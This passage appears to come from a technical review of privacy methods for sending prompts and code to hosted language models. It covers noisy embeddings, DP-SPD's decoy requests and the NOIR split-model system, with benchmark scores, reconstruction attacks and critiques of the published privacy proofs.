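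Running more blocks helped only somewhat. In a test where the client also set half the values in each vector to zero, recovery fell from 99 percent with two blocks to 70 percent with seven.

Ordinary Gaussian noise was no better. The table shows recovery from the general questions with the smallest Qwen3 model and the smallest Falcon3 model.

| Variance of the noise | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens recovered | Falcon3-1B, tokens recovered |
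|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 93% |
| 1 | 3% | 68% |

At a variance of 1, the answers became useless too. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, the model wrote about whether an investment would be profitable. The noise was not calibrated to metric differential privacy, so the figures do not translate into values of ε, but the choice is still between prompts the host can read and answers the user can't use.

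Fan and Wang propose a more targeted defence, in which the client identifies the values in its vectors that matter most for reconstruction and disturbs those. With half the values set to zero, recovery on Qwen3-0.6B fell to 31 percent, compared with 86 percent when the client removed the smallest values. The method has no differential privacy guarantee.

In one of their examples, this defence turned the host's reconstruction of the prompt into gibberish, while the model still gave a sensible answer about people who enjoy being scared and people who avoid it. But the host generates that answer, so it can tell the question's topic from it. Partly for this reason, NOIR, Nguyen and colleagues' system, keeps the last layers on the client's machine.

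### Hiding the real request among fakes

Another way to deal with visible answers is to give the host several requests and not tell it which one is real. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ask in the Crowd*, combine this with noisy embeddings in a system called DP-SPD. The client splits its request into a beginning and an ending, then does the following:

1. It adds Laplace noise to the embeddings of the beginning, once. Fresh noise for every copy would let the host average it away.
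2. It rounds the noisy beginning to tokens and asks a small local model to write several fake endings for it.
3. It adds separate noise to the real ending and to each fake one.
4. It shuffles the complete requests and sends them all. The host answers every one, and the client keeps the answer to the real one.

In their example, the request asks for the highest salary of an embedded developer with seven years of experience in the car industry. The fakes continue the beginning "what is a biggest salary for Embedded" with other jobs and places, such as a systems architect in Germany or a firmware engineer in China. If the host accepts only text, the client first rounds everything to tokens.

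Because all the requests share a beginning, the host processes it only once. With 24 fakes and 1,024-token inputs whose first 80 percent was shared, this cut the time from 3.9 seconds to 1.0 second. A single request took 0.18 seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

The beginning of the request has the ordinary metric guarantee at its own ε. The fake endings do not weaken this guarantee, because the local model generates them from only the noisy beginning. Shuffling does not strengthen it, because every copy contains the same beginning.

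Under the theorem for the ending, which compares two possible real endings after the same beginning, shuffling makes the effective ε shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of requests, except with a small failure probability δ. Another theorem covers the whole request, but only when two requests differ in either the beginning or the ending. If they differ in both, the two privacy losses add up.

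The proof for the ending relies on a condition that the experiments do not meet. With k fakes, it requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\ln(2/\delta)}{k+1}.$$

At ε = 1.5 the left side is 0.22, but with 39 fakes and a δ of one in 100,000 the right side is 4.9, so the condition fails. The client would need about 875 requests to satisfy it, and even then the formula would lower ε only from 1.5 to about 0.85 for two endings one unit apart. Liu and colleagues used between 9 and 49 fakes, which is too few for any useful δ.

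The client adds less noise because shuffling supposedly strengthens the privacy guarantee. In one setup with a target ε of 3 and nine fakes, the endings received noise at ε = 7.82. The metric guarantee at ε = 7.82 still holds, but the proof does not support the stronger guarantee at ε = 3.

### How good the answers were, and what the host could tell

Liu and colleagues measured text generation with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on Wikipedia passages (WikiText-2) and two sets of instructions with answers (Alpaca and Dolly). The table gives perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so lower is better. All protected results use 39 fakes, and r is the share of the request that counts as the ending.

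| Dataset | No protection | ε = 1.5, r = 0.2 | ε = 1.5, r = 1 | ε = 2.5, r = 0.2 | ε = 2.5, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 14.76 | 305.93 | 17.54 | 17.80 | 14.78 |
| Alpaca | 9.34 | 191.67 | 11.87 | 11.49 | 9.25 |
| Dolly | 8.55 | 160.03 | 11.31 | 11.07 | 8.73 |

On WikiText-2, noise alone gave a perplexity of 747.61 at ε = 1.5, much worse than DP-SPD's best results. Those results come at r = 1, where the whole request is the ending, so there is no shared beginning for the local model to base the fakes on or for the host to reuse. They also depend heavily on the number of fakes. At r = 1 and ε = 1.5, perplexity was 745.59 with nine fakes and 17.54 with 39. Extra fakes cannot help the host write better text, so the improvement must come from the reduced noise.

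The attacks used a different range of settings, with r between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who chose the request with the most natural wording picked the real one 13.5 percent of the time on film reviews, averaged over 9, 19 and 29 fakes, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. The rate rose to 36 percent when the fakes were unrelated sentences and to 98 percent when they were random tokens, so basing the fakes on the beginning makes them more convincing. GPT-4o mini did better than this simple attack, picking the real request 22.7 percent of the time against nine fakes and 10.3 percent against 29, roughly two to three times the rate of guessing.

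The noise hid very little. In the version that sends text, at ε = 3, rounding restored 99.9 percent of tokens. Only 18 of 20,199 tokens changed in one dataset and 323 of 262,051 in another. On real chatbot requests with nine fakes each, GPT-4o mini chose the right request 20 percent of the time and recovered its exact wording 18.25 percent of the time, so finding the real request was usually enough to read the original text.

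The privacy of DP-SPD therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to tell the fakes from the real prompt, and code is harder to disguise. If `HERON_EXEMPT` appears in the beginning of the insurance prompt, every copy contains it, and if it appears in the ending, the local model has to invent equally convincing constants for a company it knows nothing about.

A developer also sends many requests about the same project, but Liu and colleagues analyse only single requests. Because the client writes new fakes each time, a codename that recurs across requests would stand out from names that appear once. Even in a single exchange, the host generates every answer, including the real program.

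## What happened when these methods were tested on Python programming problems

Nguyen and colleagues tested word replacement and Split-and-Denoise as baselines for their own system, NOIR. They applied each method to standard Python problems, had a model write the programs, and ran the programs against unit tests. With either method, the model solved none of the problems at any ε they tried. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, and it appears to be the only published test of metric differential privacy on code generation.

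### The benchmarks

MBPP, the set of 974 short problems, covers basic skills such as loops, conditionals and simple combinations of functions. Each problem describes a function in a sentence or so and comes with tests. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems on topics such as string manipulation and number theory, with an average of 9.6 tests per problem according to Liu and colleagues, the developers of PrivCode. Nguyen and colleagues use MBPP to test writing a function from a description, and HumanEval to test completing a function that the prompt has begun. They took both sets from EvalPlus, a project that added many tests to make wrong programs less likely to pass.

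BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that are closer to everyday programming. Some are written as plain requests, and others as structured descriptions inside the code. Nguyen and colleagues test NOIR on it, but the results for the two baselines come from MBPP and HumanEval.

### The models and the score

The main model was CodeLlama-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues also used CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-instruct in some experiments. All three were small even when they came out, in 2023 and 2024.

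The model wrote two programs per problem, and Pass@1 is the share of all programs that passed every test. On HumanEval it wrote 328 programs. If all of them failed, the true success rate is probably below 1 percent.

Without privacy protection, the fine-tuned split model solved about 42 percent of the MBPP problems and just over 46 percent of the HumanEval problems. NOIR came within about one percentage point of both scores at ε = 13.

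### What the baselines produced

At ε = 13, word replacement changed nearly all the tokens in the MBPP prompts, including the test cases. Split-and-Denoise sends vectors rather than replacing tokens, but its noise moved the embeddings very far from their original positions.

Nguyen and colleagues give two different figures for the ε at which the output starts to look like code. In their results, they put it above 5,000 and add that Pass@1 was still 0, but in an earlier passage they put it at about 50,000. They do not explain the difference or say how far above 5,000 they measured Pass@1.

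Eight mechanisms that satisfy ordinary local differential privacy, including the Gaussian and Laplace mechanisms, were also tested. Their output resembled code only when ε reached about 500,000, mainly because all 4,096 numbers in an embedding share the privacy budget. At ε = 13, each number gets about 0.003, so changing its true value can alter the probability of any output by only about 0.3 percent.

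### Why the programs failed

A prompt in which nearly every token has changed contains almost nothing of the original request. Nguyen and colleagues also explain why much smaller changes can ruin a program, and the insurance prompt from the beginning is an example.

If noise turns `claim` into `refund` in the function's name, the model may write a correct function called `first_repeat_refund`, but every test will fail because the tests call `first_repeat_claim`. The client knows the right name and can easily restore it on its own machine without any loss of privacy. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention this step.

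Changes to the test case are harder to undo. The developer's test works as an example because 7055 appears twice in the list and again as the expected answer. A method that draws new noise for each occurrence could turn them into three different numbers. The list would then contain no repeat, and the example would contradict the request.

The noise also affected the template that Nguyen and colleagues put around each request. The template contains a sentence announcing a task, an instruction to act as an expert Python programmer, and headings before the request and before the answer. A model trained on this format uses the headings to identify where the request ends and its answer should start. Noise on the template therefore harms the output even when the request is intact.

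Finally, the baselines draw new noise each time a token appears. This makes variable names inconsistent. It also makes fine-tuning harder, because the model has to learn from examples in which one token has many representations. Nguyen and colleagues measured part of the distortion by comparing the angles between the embeddings of neighbouring tokens before and after adding noise. The angles changed over 33 percent less under NOIR than under the baselines.

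Even rare changes add up over a whole prompt. If each token has a 99 percent chance of arriving unchanged, a 100-token prompt arrives intact 37 percent of the time. At 95 percent per token, that falls to less than 1 percent. Some changes are harmless, but a client cannot control which tokens change.

### The noise was probably larger than ε = 13 requires

Nguyen and colleagues report the size of the noise as an L1 (Manhattan) distance, which averaged about 645,000 for Split-and-Denoise at ε = 13. By comparison, the n/ε formula gives an average noise length of 4,096/13, or about 315.

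To convert between the two, let r be the length of a noise vector that points in a random direction in n dimensions. Its L1 size is on average

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}},$$

which is about 51r for n = 4,096. Noise of length 315 should therefore give an L1 distance of about 16,100. The reported distance implies a length of about 12,600, which is 40 times as long. Uneven noise could not explain the gap, because the L1 size of a vector is never more than √n times its length. With √n = 64, an average of 645,000 needs noise at least 10,000 units long.

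The likely cause is the conversion between two meanings of ε. NOIR's ε limits how well the host can tell any two tokens apart, while the baselines' ε is a rate per unit of distance. To make the comparison fair, Nguyen and colleagues set the baselines' rate times the distance equal to NOIR's ε. The reported noise is consistent with a rate of about 0.32, which this rule gives if the distance is 40.

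That distance looks too large. NOIR builds its replacement embeddings from the values of other tokens, and their average L1 distance from the originals was about 98, which is a straight-line distance of roughly 2 by the formula above. A value of 40 would be a reasonable L1 distance between two tokens, so the conversion may have mixed up the two kinds of distance. This is an inference from the published figures, because Nguyen and colleagues do not state which distance they used.

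The table compares the two amounts of noise. The last column gives the chance that a noisy vector lies closer to its original token than to one particular other token 2 units away, calculated as in the section on why the noise usually returns the same word or an unrelated one.

| Noise | Rate per unit of distance | Average length | Average L1 distance | Closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
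| Expected if the rate is 13 | 13 | 315 | 16,100 | 58% |
| Implied by the reported distance | 0.32 | 12,600 | 645,000 | 50.2% |

With the larger noise, the original token has close to a 50 percent chance of beating any one other token. The 58 percent chance with the smaller noise is not much better, because the original has to beat all the others in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at once. At ε = 13, the baselines would almost certainly have failed with the smaller noise too.

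The conversion matters more at high ε. If ε = 5,000 were the rate itself, the noise would be less than one unit long, and word replacement would return practically every token unchanged. The model would then receive the original prompt, and a Pass@1 of 0 would make no sense. With the rate 40 times lower, the noise is about 33 units long and most tokens would still change, which fits the reported failure.

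At ε = 50,000, the noise would be about 3.3 units long by the same conversion. This is the first point at which the noise is similar in size to the distances between tokens, so it makes sense that a model given noisy vectors would begin to write something like code. Word replacement would return nearly every token unchanged at a much lower ε, around 12,000. These estimates assume that all tokens are about 2 units apart, but real tokens are less evenly spaced.

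Word replacement therefore probably has a setting at which the generated code works, but the host would then receive the prompt almost as the developer wrote it. In the earlier experiments with word embeddings, the replacements also changed abruptly from unrelated words to the original ones.

### Was the comparison fair?

Both baselines come from work on classification. Split-and-Denoise returns only one vector per text, but generating code requires a new prediction for every token. Using it for code therefore requires redesigning it, and Nguyen and colleagues do not describe how they did so.

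Nguyen and colleagues may also have skipped the step in which Mai and colleagues shorten the noisy vectors, or measured the distance between the noisy and original vectors before that step. They report a distance of thousands of units, which would be impossible after shortening.

Nguyen and colleagues also do not say whether the baselines got the same fine-tuning as NOIR. The client in NOIR trains its own layers on about 18,000 public programming examples and then on MBPP, which teaches the model to cope with the altered embeddings. Fine-tuning could matter a great deal, because NOIR scored 0 at ε = 13 when the researchers trained only the client's last layers. If the baselines ran without this training, some of the gap comes from the training rather than the type of noise.

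Nguyen and colleagues also added noise to every token, including the template. The template is the same for every request, so leaving it unchanged would reveal very little. When they tested NOIR against an attack that counts how often tokens occur, they likewise didn't treat recovered words such as "Write", "Python" and "function" as leaks, because all the prompts share them. A client could also leave Python's keywords and operators unchanged, which would preserve the syntax but let the host see the structure of the code.

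The comparison favoured the baselines in one respect, because Nguyen and colleagues matched the privacy budgets per token. The baselines use more budget each time a token recurs, while NOIR uses budget only once for each token. To give a repeated variable name the same total protection as NOIR, the baselines would have needed even more noise.

None of this makes the result at ε = 13 doubtful. The vectors that reached the host had almost no connection to the original tokens, so neither a stronger model nor better training could have recovered the request from them. The test is much less informative about the methods in general, because it leaves out the systems that choose from similar tokens, such as RanText and Cape, and InferDPT's step of rewriting the answer on the client's machine.

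### Noise in other studies of code

Two other kinds of study combine code with differential privacy, and neither measures the effect of metric noise on a prompt.

Agyemang and colleagues included a noise option in LLM-Redactor that replaces each eligible word with a similar one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), regardless of the distance between the two. At their default of ε = 4, this changes about 1.8 percent of eligible words, so the noise hides little. Adding it to redaction on code prompts reduced the share of secrets sent verbatim only from 42.8 to 42.3 percent.

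The researchers did not run any generated programs. They had a model compare answers to original prompts with answers to redacted prompts that had no noise added. The model chose the answer to the original prompt 78 percent of the time on personal text and 80 percent on configuration files. Each figure comes from 50 samples, and the comparison did not include the code prompts.

Other researchers add noise while training a code model, which does not hide the prompts but reduces performance far less. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) compared models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy and found no significant drop in performance on HumanEval. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) also reports a minimal drop for a code completion model. Each training update combines many examples, so the effects of the noise partly cancel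 out, which can't happen with a prompt that is sent only once.

### How much changed names matter

Studies that rename identifiers are the best available guide to how newer models handle altered code. Their results are a best case, because each identifier gets the same new name everywhere it appears.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of programs. They renamed the variables, functions and classes in several ways without changing what the programs do. The table gives the models' accuracy, averaged over five runs, on 96 of the more complex programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

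| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var1` | Words from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Words from another field, such as medical terms, are the closest to what word replacement produces. They lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score by 16 points and DeepSeek V3's by less than one, so sensitivity to names varies a lot between models.

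Some of the loss may come from models failing to recall memorised solutions rather than failing to understand code. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs and checked whether the models still gave the old outputs, which would suggest memorisation. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Familiar names seem to help a model recall a published solution. A company's private code has no published solution to recall, so renaming may hurt performance less there than on a benchmark.

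But private code usually has more informative names. In ClassEval, a set of longer and more realistic programs, the typical variable name has about eight characters, compared with two in LiveCodeBench. When Le and colleagues asked models to summarise what a class does, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score on ClassEval from 87.3 to 58.7. The model could still describe the code line by line, but it often missed its purpose, and in one case it no longer recognised a Minesweeper game.

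In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models translate complete programs from four other languages into Python and used tests to check the results. The programs came from versions of HumanEval. They disguised the programs with five methods, including placeholder names, random names and branches of code that never run. Averaged over all five, Pass@1 fell from 57.1 to 48.9 for CodeLlama-7B, the model in the NOIR test, and from 92.9 to 90.0 for GPT-4.1. It rose from 88.3 to 90.5 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

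Renaming alone did not lower the average score on the Java programs. The seven models averaged 54.1 percent on the originals, 58.2 percent with placeholder names and 56.6 percent with random ones. The worse names probably didn't cause the rise. One model's score went up by 13 points across the five methods, so other factors, such as how a model formats its answer, may have affected the results.

These findings look less contradictory if names matter mainly when the model cannot get the same information elsewhere. In the translation test, the model had the complete program. In the completion test by Shen and colleagues, it had only the first part of a function and no description of the task, so the names were among its few clues. When Shen and colleagues tested code that made a variable's type clear from context, changing the variable's name moved accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage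 points.

A clear description of the task could therefore make up for altered names in a code prompt. But word-by-word noise changes the English description as well as the code, so the description is no longer clear.

Wrong names can also do more harm than placeholders. Shen and colleagues showed models a piece of code with two descriptions and asked which was correct. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99 percent of the time with placeholder names, the same as with the original names, but only 76 percent of the time when the names came from the program the other description belonged to. Prompting and fine-tuning did not remove the effect.

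Noise that swaps one real word for another produces this kind of misleading name. Having the host's model work out the original names before doing the task is risky even without random noise. When Wen and colleagues had seven models restore the disguised code before translating it, six did worse than when they translated the disguised code directly. GPT-4.1's score fell from 90.0 to 86.8.

In one Java program that added up an array, the restored version stopped one element too early. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found a related problem, in which the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised code.

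## NOIR: one fixed random embedding for each token

The baselines in that test drew new noise every time a token appeared. In NOIR, the client instead replaces every embedding in the model's vocabulary with a random one before sending any prompts, then reuses that replacement whenever the token appears. If `claims` appears ten times in a pasted function, all ten copies start from the same vector, so the model can still treat them as one variable. However, this repetition can also help the host infer the hidden text.

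### The design

Nguyen and colleagues split CodeLlama-7B as in their test without noise. Of its 32 attention blocks, the client runs the first (the encoder) and the last four (the decoder). The client and host set up the system as follows:

1. The client copies the public vocabulary and randomises every embedding in it.
2. The client gives each token a new random number in place of its public one and keeps the numbering secret.
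3. The client and the host fine-tune the split model together on programming examples.

The client looks up each token's secret vector, runs the vectors through its encoder and sends the result to the host. The host passes it through the middle blocks and sends back the output, which the client's decoder turns into the next token of the program. The client then encodes that token in the same way, so every new token needs a round trip. Unlike in DP-SPD or InferDPT, the host never writes out the program.

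Fine-tuning is necessary because the host's blocks were trained on the public embeddings and can't use the random ones at first. In each training step, the client compares the decoder's prediction with the correct next token and computes gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the error. It sends the gradient at the boundary to the host, which continues the calculation back through its own blocks and returns the gradient the client needs to adjust the encoder. The host can also train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights for its blocks. Without the LoRA, performance drops by about 2 percent.

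These gradients depend on the number of the correct token, so a host could work backwards from them to the token itself if they used the public numbering. Because the numbering is secret, the gradient for `function` might instead lead the host to `jump`.

Leaks through gradients are easy to overlook. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* describes a different split system that passed its privacy evaluation despite such a leak. The client hid real data among decoys, but the decoys' gradients were always exactly zero, revealing which rows were real. NOIR does not have this flaw because it uses no decoys.

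The host's layers contribute to the answers. When Nguyen's team removed them and connected the encoder directly to the decoder, the model solved none of the problems at ε = 13. Giving the client more decoder blocks improved the scores, but adding encoder blocks did not.

### Randomising the vocabulary

The client treats each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding (its features) separately. Let N be the size of the vocabulary, m the number of features, and e_t^i the value of feature i for token t. The client either keeps that value or replaces it with the value that some other token k has for the same feature:

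$$\Pr[\text{keep } e_t^i] = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+N-1}, \qquad \Pr[\text{replace with } e_k^i] = \frac{(N-1)\,q_k}{e^{\beta_i}+N-1},$$

$$q_k = \frac{e^{-|e_t^i-e_k^i|/m}}{\sum_{l} e^{-|e_t^i-e_l^i|/m}}.$$

The weight q_k is larger for values closer to the original, so the method should choose similar replacements more often. Nguyen and colleagues call the method adaptive randomised response.

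The parameter β_i controls how often the client keeps the original value. The client sets it as high as the privacy budget allows, so the original value is e^(ε_i) times as likely as the least likely replacement. Each feature gets an equal share of the budget, ε_i = ε/m, and by composition the shares add up to ε for the whole embedding.

### How the guarantee differs from metric differential privacy

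NOIR's definition applies ordinary local differential privacy to a token's embedding. The exponent has no distance term, so `price` is as hard to distinguish from `while` as from `cost`.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that NOIR's client, unlike the baselines, can reuse a token for free, because reusing the random vocabulary is post-processing.

That argument has a gap, because post-processing must not use the private data again. The private data here is the prompt, and the client uses it whenever it chooses which vectors to send. The embedding table that the client randomised was already public.

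The two-token prompt `claim claim` always produces two identical vectors, while `claim refund` produces two different ones, so anyone who saw the vectors could tell the prompts apart with certainty. No finite ε bounds the privacy loss for that pair. In practice, the encoder mixes in position and context before anything leaves the client's machine, which makes the repetition harder to see, but the proofs don't measure how much harder.

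### Scores on the Python benchmarks

The table gives Pass@1 with NOIR's protection. The training column counts public programming examples.

| Model | Training examples | ε | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18,000 | 1 | 32.22 | 31.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 18,000 | 13 | 41.71 | 45.76 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 18,000 | 13 | 39.2 | not given |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | up to 376,000 | 13 | 59.3 | 46.3 |
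| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 376,000 | 27 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | not given | not given | 83.6 | 85.4 |

CodeLlama's scores barely drop at ε = 13, but the stricter ε = 1 lowers them by roughly a quarter on MBPP and a third on HumanEval. Nguyen and colleagues suggest compensating by generating ten programs per problem and keeping one that passes the tests. At ε = 1, at least one of the ten programs was correct for 50.01 percent of MBPP problems and 49.24 percent of HumanEval problems. These scores are higher than the unprotected model's Pass@1, but the unprotected model would also do better with ten attempts. The developer also needs tests good enough to identify a correct program.

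CodeQwen started from a higher score, about 67.9 on MBPP without protection, and NOIR lowered it to 39.2 with 18,000 training examples. Adding Python code from a large public collection closed most of the gap, and raising ε to 27 closed most of the rest. For ε = 13 with the enlarged training data, the paper reports both 59.3 and 54.8 on MBPP, apparently in the same setting.

On BigCodeBench, which has more realistic tasks, CodeQwen with NOIR scored 31.1 at ε = 27, compared with 31.7 for the original model. This is the best evidence that NOIR can work on more than short exercises, although both scores are low and ε is large.

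The abstract reports higher scores: 76.7 on MBPP, 77.4 on HumanEval and 38.7 on BigCodeBench. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which model or ε produced these scores, and no experiment in the paper matches them. The scores lie between the results for CodeQwen and the 32-billion-parameter model, and those for MBPP and HumanEval are both exactly 11.5 points above CodeQwen's at ε = 27. The abstract gives the BigCodeBench loss as 1.77 percent, close to the 1.8 percent reported for CodeQwen, so the 38.7 may come from the same model on the benchmark's other format. That would not explain the MBPP and HumanEval figures. The CodeQwen results are safer to cite because the paper gives their training size, ε and the score without protection.

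The 32-billion-parameter model has the best scores, including 47.2 on BigCodeBench, but without an unprotected score from the same test, it is unclear how much the protection reduced performance.

A pilot outside programming has a similar problem. Qwen3-32B with NOIR at ε = 27 scored 66.5 on the reasoning part of LiveBench, a general benchmark, while the original model scores 48.2 on the public leaderboard. It also scored higher on following instructions (70.2 against 17.8) but lower on language (41.3 against 55.0). Random noise does not make a model better at reasoning, so the gains must come from fine-tuning on about 2.7 million examples, which the original model did not have.

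### What the attacks recovered

Nguyen and colleagues attacked NOIR with the same methods they used in their test without noise. A "gist" means enough overlap with the original to count as a leak.

| What the host recovered | No defence | NOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gist of MBPP prompts without test cases | 96% | 7% (ε = 1) |
| Gist of MBPP prompts with test cases | 51% | 7% (ε = 1) |
| Correct tokens in MBPP prompts | 28% | 2.8% |
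| Correct tokens in MBPP programs | 100% | 10.8% |
| Package, function or variable names | 98% | 3.8% |
| Gist of HumanEval programs | 99% | 0% |
| HumanEval programs that pass a shared test | 46% | 0% |

With CodeQwen at ε = 27, the success rates were also about zero.

The researchers then switched off the two secret components one at a time. When the client used the public token numbering, the host could reconstruct the code again. When the client used the public embeddings, the host could reconstruct the prompts. The random vocabulary alone therefore did not protect the generated program. The secret numbering has no ε, and its protection depends on keeping it secret.

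These attacks test whether the host can read the client's vectors with publicly available tools. The main prompt attack uses a model trained to turn vectors back into text. To train it properly against NOIR, the host would need examples of text paired with vectors from the client's secret vocabulary, which it cannot get by querying the client's encoder. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how hard the secret mapping is to learn by other means.

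Joint fine-tuning could supply those pairs. In the experiments, the client fine-tuned on CodeAlpaca, a public set of about 18,000 programming examples, while the host processed the vectors. A host that suspected this could download CodeAlpaca and match its texts to the vectors by their length in tokens, which would give it thousands of texts paired with their encrypted versions. Nguyen and colleagues say that a client can add public data without disclosing which data it used, but they do not test whether a host could work it out.

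### Cost and speed

The client needs a good graphics card, but not one powerful enough to run the whole model. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that if the client runs five of CodeLlama's 32 blocks, its fine-tuning costs fall by 71.9 percent compared with fine-tuning the full model. They also claim a roughly tenfold saving for the client overall, which is more than these figures imply. The host saves 15.6 percent because it runs fewer blocks.

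Fine-tuning CodeQwen with 18,000 examples used 49.9 GB of memory on one 80 GB A100 card, and renting equivalent hardware from Amazon would cost about $152. With 376,000 examples, it used 67.7 GB and would cost $2,394. The best CodeQwen scores required the larger run.

The 32-billion-parameter version wrote 21.49 tokens per second, or one about every 47 milliseconds, compared with 22.96 tokens per second for the same model on a single server. However, the client's and host's machines were in the same cloud region, and each had its own A100. If the client were in an office with a 50-millisecond round trip to the host, each token would take about 97 milliseconds, roughly halving the speed.

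NOIR also needs a host that agrees to split its model. Nguyen and colleagues concede that large model vendors may have little reason to do so, and expect independent companies to offer it with open models. They tried using a trained adapter to connect the client's blocks to a closed middle section, with Llama-3.1-8B standing in for the closed model. Pass@1 on MBPP was 2.8 percent after training on 18,000 examples and 12.4 percent after 100,000, which they call far from usable. The host also can't screen requests, for example for malware, because it can't read them.

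### How much of an embedding survives

Nguyen and colleagues describe NOIR's noise as negligible. The printed formula implies the opposite.

At ε = 13 with 4,096 features, each feature has a budget of 13/4,096, or about 0.0032. Keeping the original value is therefore only 0.3 percent more likely than choosing the least likely replacement. CodeLlama's vocabulary offers 31,999 replacements for each feature, so the client keeps the original value about once in 32,000 tries. With 4,096 features per token, only about one token in eight would keep any of its original values.

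The preference for similar values also almost vanishes, because the formula divides the difference between two values by 4,096. The average L1 distance between randomised and original embeddings is 98, or 0.024 per feature. Dividing 0.024 by 4,096 gives 0.000006, so a replacement that differs by the average amount is only 0.0006 percent less likely than an identical one. The client is in effect picking each feature from a random token.

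That fits the reported distance, because if every feature comes from a random token, the new embedding should be about as far from the original as any two tokens are from each other. The distance is tiny compared with Split-and-Denoise's, but still large enough to erase the token's identity. NOIR's better score for preserving the angles between tokens also doesn't require any information about individual tokens to survive. Picking values from the same table keeps each feature's average, which all the embeddings share, while very large noise hides it.

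A fixed random vector can stand in for a token because fine-tuning can teach the encoder what the vector means. This would explain why more training data helped CodeQwen so much. It would also mean that the model can't interpret tokens absent from the training data. Short benchmark exercises use common tokens, but a company's code may contain rare ones.

If this explanation were right, ε should make no difference to the scores. The chance of keeping a feature hardly changes between ε = 1 and ε = 27, so the vocabularies would be equally random. To keep half of the features, the client would need an ε of about 42,500. But CodeLlama's HumanEval score rose from 31.1 to 45.76 between ε = 1 and ε = 13, and CodeQwen's rose from 46.3 to 65.9 between ε = 13 and ε = 27. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump of almost 20 points, even with only 164 problems.

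The software may therefore follow a different rule from the printed one and keep more of each embedding at higher ε. If so, the stated ε would not describe the protection clients received. Differences between training runs could also be the cause, but the paper reports no repeated runs to check this.

The released code should show which rule the experiments used. In the USENIX Security artifact review, NOIR received the badge for available code but not the badges for working code and reproduced results, according to secartifacts' *Results*. The missing badges don't mean that the code failed a check, since only the availability check was mandatory, according to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*.

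### The bound for a single token

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit on how well the host can guess which token lies behind one randomised embedding. Its chance of being right is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+N-1}.$$

| ε | 32,000 tokens (CodeLlama) | 151,000 tokens (newer models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0085% | 0.0018% |
| 9 | 20% | 5% |
| 13 | 93% | 75% |
| 27 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

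At ε = 1 the bound is a strong guarantee. At ε = 13, where most of the published CodeLlama results come from, the host could identify up to nine tokens in ten without violating the bound. At ε = 27 the bound gives no guarantee. These are upper limits. Under the printed formula, a host comparing one vector with the public table would learn almost nothing at any of these settings, but that protection comes from the particular way the formula behaves, which the bound and its ε do not describe.

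The bound also assumes that the host initially considers every token equally likely. In Python, an opening bracket is far more common than most other tokens, so a real host could start with a better guess.

### The proof for whole prompts

Nguyen and colleagues then consider whole prompts. They say that at ε = 13, with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the host's chance of recovering the gist of a 200-token prompt, meaning at least 40 tokens, or 20 percent, is below 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. They compare this with guessing an eight-letter password.

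The proof incorrectly bounds the chance of getting at least 40 tokens right by the chance of getting exactly 40 right. The first chance is at least as large as the second, because "at least 40" includes exactly 40.

The formula also covers only the case where the first 40 tokens are right, but there are about 2 × 10⁴² ways to choose 40 positions out of 200.

Nguyen's team allow for a host that uses the surrounding text to guess the next token, which raises its chance of success on each token by up to 0.146. Their formula gives the host about an 8 in a million chance of recovering the gist without this help and about 1 in 9 trillion with it, although extra information should not lower the host's chance.

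A corrected calculation uses the per-token limit of 75 percent. A host that reached this limit on every token would get about 149 of the 200 right on average and would almost certainly pass 40, so the corrected bound is close to 100 percent and gives no useful guarantee. At ε = 9 the limit per token is 5 percent, and the corrected chance of recovering 40 tokens is tiny if context doesn't help. Adding the same allowance of 0.146 for context raises the limit to about 20 percent and the chance to about one half.

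Even the corrected calculation treats each token as a separate guess. But NOIR uses the same vector for every copy of a token, so a host that works out which vector represents `claims` can identify every occurrence of that token.

### A substitution cipher for tokens

At the settings that produce good code, NOIR's protection therefore depends mostly on keeping a fixed mapping secret. The mapping resembles a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another one throughout a message. An attacker can break such a cipher given a long enough message, because some letters are more common than others and some words are easy to guess. Code has many similar patterns. A vector that often comes at the start of a function probably represents `def`, and the one after the arguments probably represents a colon.

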